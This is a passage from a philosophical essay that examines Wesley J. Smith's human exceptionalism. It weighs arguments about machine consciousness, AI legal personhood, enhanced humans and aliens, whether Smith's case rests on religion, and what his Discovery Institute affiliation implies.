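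This assumes what Smith needs to show. Singer and Sagan had already excluded machines built only to mimic consciousness, and were asking about the others. The fact that somebody made a thing doesn't settle whether it is conscious. The premise about programming is also outdated, because developers now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing instead of writing out the rules of conversation. But this training also creates a problem for Singer and Sagan's test. The resulting model can talk fluently about feelings whether or not it has any, and reading its code won't reveal whether it does.

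Writing in *National Review* as a fellow of the Discovery Institute, Smith quotes the physician William Hurlbut, who says that human consciousness is "not mere computation" and depends on our whole body and on the neural machinery of feeling and action. If Hurlbut is right, more processing power alone will never make a computer conscious. This is a serious position, but it doesn't obviously exclude an artificial being with a body and something like our nervous system.

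### Consciousness, moral status and law

Smith and his critics tend to conflate three questions: whether a machine could be conscious, whether a conscious machine would have moral status, and whether the law should make it a person. Smith is confident that no machine could be conscious, so he rarely has to address the second question. But he already accepts that an animal's capacity to suffer creates duties toward it. If he is wrong about machines and one could feel pain, people would owe it at least what they owe a suffering pig. Smith could insist that only the pain of living things counts, but he would have to justify that distinction.

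The law is a separate matter because it already treats corporations as persons, though nobody thinks they are conscious. Legislators can create legal persons for practical reasons. In a 2025 *Newsweek* article, Istvan argued on practical grounds that we should give robots rights so that one day they will show us mercy. Smith answered with his usual point that past exclusions wronged people who were inherently equal. This misses Istvan's argument, which doesn't depend on whether robots deserve rights. A more relevant objection would be that rights might not make a dangerous machine any safer.

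According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, the US states of Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI. Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would also declare AI systems "non-sentient entities", though a law cannot change whether they are sentient.

### A new kind of moral agent

Even if Smith is right that worth comes from belonging to a kind that is moral by nature, human exceptionalism doesn't follow from that principle alone. He also needs the premise that humans are the only such kind, which he supports by saying that we know of no other. This premise is a factual claim that a discovery or an invention could overturn.

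An intelligent alien species is the simplest test. Its members might argue about right and wrong, keep promises and blame one another for cruelty. They would be alive, nobody would have programmed them, and it would be perverse to deny that they had a nature, so none of Smith's objections to robots would apply. By his argument that worth depends on the nature of one's kind, these aliens would have the highest worth, including their infants and members with brain injuries. Human exceptionalism, the view that only humans have this worth, would then be false, but Smith's reason for valuing humans would be just as good.

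Whether enhanced descendants of humans would count as persons on Smith's view depends on what he means by a kind. If he means a biological species, somewhere in a long series of small genetic changes a child would be born without the rights its parents had. Hughes asks in *Beyond The Human Race* which genes are supposed to matter, and doubts that we would deny citizenship to people born to human parents but without the genes for hairlessness or upright posture. If Smith means a moral nature, the descendants keep their worth.

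One of Smith's own arguments supports the second reading. He wrote in 2006 that our ancestors were fully human despite their far simpler technology. Cannon (2006), in *Transhumanists Are Not Oppressive Cave Dwellers*, replied that technology now drives human evolution more than biology does, and that it has made us fundamentally different from our ancestors. Smith has the stronger argument if the question is about moral nature, since cave painters could presumably wrong one another and know it. But if the advances from fire to moon landings didn't change our moral nature, gene therapy and brain implants needn't change it either.

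Smith also has a practical reason to include the enhanced. Arina Grossu Agnew, who interviewed Smith for a podcast, asked in the episode notes whether other people become expendable if some are "upgradeable". Under the kind argument they do not, because no amount of added intelligence would raise anyone's worth above the rest. Personhood theorists can say the same if they treat personhood as a threshold, but not if they treat it as a matter of degree.

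Machines are the hardest case, and here Smith makes a claim of principle, that robots would have no nature at all. But if a nature is only what members of a kind can normally do, a line of machines that normally reasoned about right and wrong would have a moral nature. Smith could reply that a nature has to be something nobody designed, but then he must explain why design matters. Parents who chose their child's genes would have partly designed the child, and he surely wouldn't think the child worth any less.

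Smith's best reply is probably that machines aren't alive. An embryo develops into a moral agent by itself, while engineers assemble a machine from parts. This could explain why a faulty machine lacks the standing of a disabled human. Without a difference like this, the argument that a being's worth depends on its kind would give a robot that failed at the factory the same worth as the working ones, which hardly anyone would accept. But the difference doesn't explain why a machine that really did deliberate and feel should have no moral worth.

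In *AI Machines*, Smith warns that if we accept machines or chimpanzees as people, our value will "cease to be seen as intrinsic or unique". Our value would no longer be unique, but intrinsic worth is worth that a being has in itself, and it doesn't shrink when others have it too. Smith fears that ranking people by their capacities would undermine human equality, but we could recognise another kind of being as people without ranking anyone that way.

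### Where they stand in 2026

Smith hasn't moved, and his June column repeats the case he made against machines in 2009.

In October, Hughes returned to *Humanity's End*, a 2010 book in which the bioethicist Nick Agar had named him as one of four transhumanist opponents. Agar argued that radically enhanced humans would come to see their interests as separate from ours, and that we have no obligation to create beings who will replace or govern us. Hughes still thinks this is wrong about enhanced humans, because they would arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate, and a woman with a neural prosthesis would still vote, pay taxes and grieve. But he now thinks Agar's argument is strong against wholly alien machine minds, which could differ from us far more than any mammal does and which companies are building for profit. He proposes a "conservative immigration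 policy for machines", under which democratic states would decide whether self-willed AI should emerge at all and extend the legal status of machine minds only as they earned our trust.

Hughes still holds much of his 2004 view. He bases moral status on sentience and consciousness rather than species, calls the boundary between human and posthuman arbitrary, and thinks a machine could qualify. But he now writes that legal personhood should be "a potential destination" for machines, not a starting assumption. The 2004 essay did not call for this delay. He now also requires newcomers to the moral circle to be prepared to live with us in rough equality, under moral codes that both sides can understand.

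Hughes says of this condition, "So far, human beings are the only creatures we know of who fit", a claim Smith could also make. The condition is hard to reconcile with the claims of great apes, which Hughes took seriously in 2004, because apes can't agree to a moral code with us. It also makes more sense for citizenship than for moral status. A state might reasonably refuse a vote to a machine it didn't trust, but if the machine were conscious it could still suffer, and people might still owe it something. Hughes is also more vulnerable than he was in 2004 to the objection Smith made against Munkittrick, because he now speaks of "degrees of sentience and consciousness". The deepest difference between Hughes and Smith is still that evidence of the right kind of machine mind would change Hughes's answer but not Smith's, since Smith has said "never".

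In *The Rights Monster* (2026), Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre oppose AI personhood because they think current systems probably aren't conscious, and that any consciousness these systems did have would not be the unified, lasting kind that personhood requires. They also think almost any legal rights for AI would lead to more rights until humans lost control. Their argument doesn't start from species membership, and in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026) Hoel calls it "inappropriate to foreclose AI personhood" merely because a system runs on silicon.

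## Is the argument religious, and does the Discovery Institute matter?

Critics who call Smith's argument religious can mean at least three things: that he holds his view because of his faith, that only believers have reason to accept one of his premises, or that the Discovery Institute, which employs him, promotes his work for religious ends.

Each charge needs its own evidence. To show a religious motive, a critic needs facts about Smith, such as private remarks that differ from his public ones. To find a religious premise, a critic only has to remove God from the argument and check whether it loses any support. A charge about the institute needs evidence of its plans. Proving one charge doesn't prove the others. For example, a monk supported by his monastery can write a sound geometry proof for religious reasons.

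### Smith's motives

In the 2006 IEET essay, Dvorsky wrote that Smith places humans "somewhere between the beasts and gods", and that "the allusion to religious sensibilities is inescapable" even in secular language. His evidence is that Smith's view resembles older religious ideas about our place in the world. This resemblance is weak evidence of why Smith holds the view, since plenty of secular people hold ideas with a religious past.

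Singer and Sagan were more definite. In *Free Inquiry*, they inferred a religious motive from what they took to be Smith's refusal to consider that the brain might be a very complex machine. If God created us, they reasoned, we might have a soul that no machine could have. This explains why a believer might agree with Smith, but it doesn't show that Smith reasoned this way. An atheist could also think that living brains produce consciousness in a way that computers can't copy. The passages they quoted from Smith are about life, free will and experience, and don't mention God.

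Smith protested that he "never brought religion up" and thought it irrelevant. But a few lines earlier in the same reply, he wrote that the idea of the brain as a machine "implies a designer, or a least, a purpose". He added that any such thing is "verboten in Singer-style atheistic materialism".

Smith may only have been making a point about the word "machine", which is awkward for an atheist to use about the brain because people build machines for a purpose. That would be a quibble, because Singer and Sagan plainly meant a physical system that works by ordinary causes, and they went on to say how evolution could have produced one. Or he may think that anything as intricate as a brain needs a designer, which is close to the central claim of intelligent design. His jab at atheism makes the second reading somewhat more likely. If the second reading is right, religion had more to do with his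 thinking about brains than his protest suggests.

Still, Smith doesn't use the remark in his argument about robots, and it works against that argument. He says that a robot's apparent consciousness would merely result from its designers' programming. But if our brains also had a designer, designed things can be conscious.

Smith is religious. He says in *Streaming the Ancient Faith* that he has been Eastern Orthodox since 2007, and he has discussed human exceptionalism on Orthodox radio. But Dvorsky was already attacking his view in 2006, so this conversion can't have produced it. An earlier faith might have produced it, or his convictions about human worth might have helped draw him to a church.

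Smith's motives have little bearing on his argument, and the same is true of Singer's. Smith calls appealing to an opponent's hidden motives an "intellectually lazy crutch", but he does it too. In First Things' *More on Secular Bases for Exceptionalism*, he writes that some critics "hate religion" and attack exceptionalism to undermine faith. His reply to Singer also ends by claiming that what is "really going on" is a plan to destroy the West's focus on the worth of the individual.

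### Is there a religious premise?

The conservative writer John Derbyshire, who had rejected human exceptionalism along with his religious faith, claimed that Smith gives humans a special place because we are "chosen and gifted by God". Smith answered in First Things' *John Derbyshire Resorts to Straw Man Arguments Against Human Exceptionalism*, "My position is entirely secularly based", and reprinted his core arguments to prove it. Derbyshire was wrong, because these arguments don't rely on God. They are about our ability to create, to plan ahead and to care about other species. Smith says an elephant will defend a calf in its herd from a lion but doesn't care when the same lion kills a zebra. People, by contrast, protect California sea lions by law even though the animals compete with them for salmon.

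In 2010, an interviewer for Salvo asked Smith whether his case works without religion. Smith reposted the exchange at First Things as *WJS on Animal Rights, Human Exceptionalism, and Moral Agency*. He replied that humans are the only species "created, designed, or evolved—take your pick" to be moral agents. The interviewer pressed him on whether anyone can talk about moral agency without appealing to some higher authority. Smith said that every society in history has believed in some sort of morality, so we must be hardwired for it. This shows only that humans make moral judgments, but the interviewer seems to have been asking what could give those judgments authority.

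In *Human Exceptionalism Without God?*, Smith quotes a fuller version, in which humans are moral beings by nature "whether through creation, intelligent design, or random evolution". This is a good answer to the charge of a religious premise, because anyone can test it. If evolution alone produced us, humans still reason about right and wrong, so Smith's premise about our moral nature is just as true. But on any account of our origins, he lacks a reason why moral beings should have the highest worth. A believer could say that God made humans in his image, but Smith chooses not to use that reason and offers no other. None of his stated premises is religious, then, but believers will find it easier than other readers to supply the missing reason.

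W. Ross Blackburn, an Anglican pastor in North Carolina, noticed the gap from the believer's side. He shares Smith's view of human worth, but in Catholic Exchange's *Evolution and Morality* (2012) he argues that a secular case can't support it. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Smith sets humans apart by traits such as rationality, creativity and moral agency, and then says that humans who lack these traits count equally.
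2. He explains this by saying that our moral nature remains when its expressions are missing. But a squirrel and a flower have natures of their own that remain in the same way, so having a nature doesn't make a being special.
3. The traits don't explain it either, because nothing in secular terms shows that thinking abstractly matters more than being able to fly.
4. So the claim that humans are exceptional is a first principle, which Smith can't prove and which not everyone shares.

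Blackburn concludes that Smith "argues religiously" and that atheists do too, because the existence and the absence of God are both presuppositions.

The numbered steps are strong, and a secular philosopher could accept nearly all of them. The conclusion depends on calling every unproven first principle religious. In that sense Singer's ethics is religious too, so calling Smith's argument religious doesn't identify a flaw particular to it. Blackburn's own alternative has a similar difficulty. He claims only that "thus saith the Lord" is no less compelling than "because I say so", and a sceptic can still ask why God's word should settle what a life is worth.

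Blackburn also argues that evolution can't account for morality, because it is an amoral process in which the strong survive. This is less convincing, because an amoral process could produce moral animals, just as a process without sight produced animals that see. He is right that we can't learn from evolution how we ought to live, but Smith never says that we can.

Smith answered Blackburn by distinguishing belief from faith. We often reach a belief by weighing arguments and evidence, he says, while faith rests on neither. He grants that perhaps nobody can prove human exceptionalism "to a metaphysical certainty", but he thinks people can discover and demonstrate it, because we can study how human nature differs from animal nature, whereas we can't study the soul that way. The distinction works for the factual half of his case, since researchers can investigate whether chimpanzees hold one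 another responsible for what they do. But no observation could show that being responsible makes a life worth more, which is what Blackburn had called unproven.

Smith then added a tactical argument in the *Human Life Review*'s symposium on the question. He wrote that an appeal to the image of God fails as soon as the listener says, "So what? I don't believe in God." Blackburn's essay had already cited the abolitionists and Martin Luther King, who changed public policy using openly biblical language. Both men may be right about different audiences, but neither point shows whose premise is true. According to First Things' *Tell It Like It Is* (2012), all nine contributors agreed that human life is inviolable but differed over how to argue for it. Jennifer Lahl, the head of the Center for Bioethics and Culture, said that religion wasn't necessary. Her example, which Smith quotes, was Hippocrates,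 a pagan who refused to perform euthanasia or abortion. But pagans believed in gods, and the Hippocratic oath opens by swearing to Apollo.

### Are secular starting points any better?

Smith's critics, like Smith, rely on unproven first principles. Singer holds that equal interests deserve equal consideration, which no experiment could establish. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* makes an entirely secular argument, but its writers can only hope that most readers will find its premises plausible.

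Almost everyone accepts that suffering matters, and all of us know why from our own pain. Smith accepts it too, since he thinks people must treat animals humanely. But his opponents dispute his principle that only humans have the highest worth. A critic like Kazez, who says only that we shouldn't cause unnecessary harm, therefore starts from a less disputed premise than Smith does.

But the modest principle refutes human exceptionalism only if a critic adds that nothing else gives humans greater worth, and this stronger claim can have startling results. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong consider the idea that we owe a being concern in proportion to its capacity for experiences such as pain and pleasure. Suppose an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity. The world's insects, about ten million trillion of them, would then count for as much as ten trillion people, more than a thousand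 times the number alive, and their welfare might be our highest ethical priority. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt that suffering and pleasure are all that count. A critic who still thinks they are needs an argument, just as Smith does.

### A Catholic case against exceptionalism

The Catholic theologian Charles Camosy, whom First Things' *Corky Is A Person* identifies as Smith's critic, rejected human exceptionalism. This suggests that the idea is not simply Christian doctrine in secular language. In a 2012 *Weekly Standard* article, Smith warned that activists were hoping judges would "bootstrap animals into the moral community". Camosy replied in Catholic Moral Theology's *The "Real and Present Threat" of Non-Human Personhood?* that the law already treats dogs as part of that community, since the football player Michael Vick went to prison for abusing them. He also wrote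 that "Christians know that human beings are not exceptional".

Camosy relies on Thomas Aquinas, who gave humans a modest place in creation, below the angels. In this tradition, a person is a "substance of a rational and relational nature", a metaphysical category rather than a biological one. It includes both humans and angels, and Camosy thinks it may also include some animals and even aliens. He shares Smith's worries about how we treat unborn, disabled and sick people, but he denies that respect for chimpanzees takes anything away from these people.

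His definition still depends on a being's nature, so he keeps the part of Smith's theory that protects disabled humans but drops the claim that only humans qualify. Other Christians, including Blackburn, understand the tradition differently. But if a Christian can reject the word "only" in Smith's definition, proving that Smith reasons from Christianity would not explain why he includes it.

In January 2021, five Catholic theologians asked New York's highest court for permission to support a lawsuit on behalf of Happy, an elephant living alone at the Bronx Zoo. Their *Notice of Motion of Catholic Theologians* (Berkman, Camosy et al., 2021) offered a brief on whether Catholic principles entitled Happy to move to a sanctuary. Smith opposes lawsuits of this kind. Yet the notes to the Discovery Institute's *Dr. Charles Camosy on Current Trends in Bioethics*, an episode of Smith's podcast, describe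 Camosy as one of the most impressive "defenders of human exceptionalism in bioethics today". Presumably this is because the two men agree about equality among humans, which matters more to Smith than Camosy's views on elephants.

### The Discovery Institute

The Discovery Institute, founded in Seattle in 1990, is the main organisation behind intelligent design, the claim that a designing intelligence best explains features of living things. The scientific community rejects this claim. The institute's internal plan from 1998, the Wedge document, leaked the following year. Its writers wanted to overturn "the stifling dominance of the materialist worldview" in favour of "a science consonant with Christian and theistic convictions", and to start major new debates on "life issues". In *Kitzmiller v. Dover* (2005), eleven parents sued a Pennsylvania school board over a policy of telling pupils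 about intelligent design. Judge John E. Jones III ruled for the parents, finding that intelligent design is not science and can't be separated from its religious origins. *Understanding Creationism after Kitzmiller* (2007) describes particularly damaging evidence from the drafts of an intelligent-design textbook, whose writers replaced "creation" with "design" throughout just after the Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that public schools could not teach creationism.

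The institute calls the controversy over the document an urban legend and says that its fellows include agnostics. But the document is good evidence of a religious aim, and its mention of "life issues" suggests why the institute would want a writer on bioethics. The document doesn't show that Smith's own writing follows a plan. Neither Dvorsky nor Singer and Sagan offered evidence about him comparable to those textbook drafts.

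Smith addressed his connection to the Discovery Institute in *Some Truth on Intelligent Design* (First Things, 2005), ten months before the Kitzmiller ruling. He complained that opponents in debates used the institute's reputation to suggest that his "secular-based advocacy" was religion in disguise. He wrote, "I am not part of the ID work at Discovery", and added that it wasn't his field. But he also called intelligent design science, denied that it was creationism, and thought it might be as plausible as the idea that life is an accident of physics.

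He has stayed on friendly terms with that side of the institute. He discussed transhumanism on its intelligent-design podcast, ID the Future, in the episode *Wesley J. Smith on the Transhumanist Wasteland*. On his own podcast, he has three times interviewed Stephen Meyer, who directs the institute's intelligent-design work. Scientific opinion about intelligent design hasn't softened since the ruling, despite the claim in the notes for Discovery Institute's *Stephen C. Meyer on "The Story of Everything"* that scientists increasingly accept that there is a Creator behind the universe.

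Smith's remarks about evolution don't fit together easily. "Take your pick" suggests he doesn't mind how we came to exist. But in the 2009 Salvo interview, he said that "Darwinists and other materialists" reject all distinctions between species because we share genes and evolved from the same ooze. Few biologists would say this describes them, and someone can accept that humans evolved and still think humans matter most. Perhaps he is objecting to a philosophy he calls Darwinism, not to evolution as history. That would be consistent with his secular argument, but he doesn't make that distinction in the interview.

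Kazez suspected a link between Smith's employer and his 2010 book. Smith's colleagues worry that evolution is eroding human specialness, Kazez wrote, and Smith worries that animal advocacy threatens human self-esteem, so maybe that is why he works there. A colleague of Smith's partly confirmed this guess in a Beliefnet column that recommended the book to anyone who didn't see why the debate over evolution was urgent. The column argued that Darwinism erases the protection people earn "simply by being human" and so opens the way to Singer's ethics.

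The column shows that someone at the institute saw Smith's book as useful to the campaign against Darwinism. It also contradicts Smith, who has spent years arguing that human worth doesn't depend on the biblical idea that humans bear God's image. The colleague writes that if we discard that idea, Singer's standards "seem entirely plausible". Even if accepting evolution had terrible moral effects, that would not be evidence against evolution.

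A writer's employer matters most when readers have to take the writer's word for something. Smith asks for trust when he describes laboratories and farms, or when he says what science has shown about minds. His employer, the Discovery Institute, has promoted a rejected theory as science, so readers have good reason to check those claims elsewhere. But they can examine every step of his argument from moral agency to human worth for themselves, and its strength doesn't depend on where he works. Likewise, Hughes co-founded a think tank that favours human enhancement, which is a reason to check his forecasts about the technology but doesn't refute his case for nonhuman persons.
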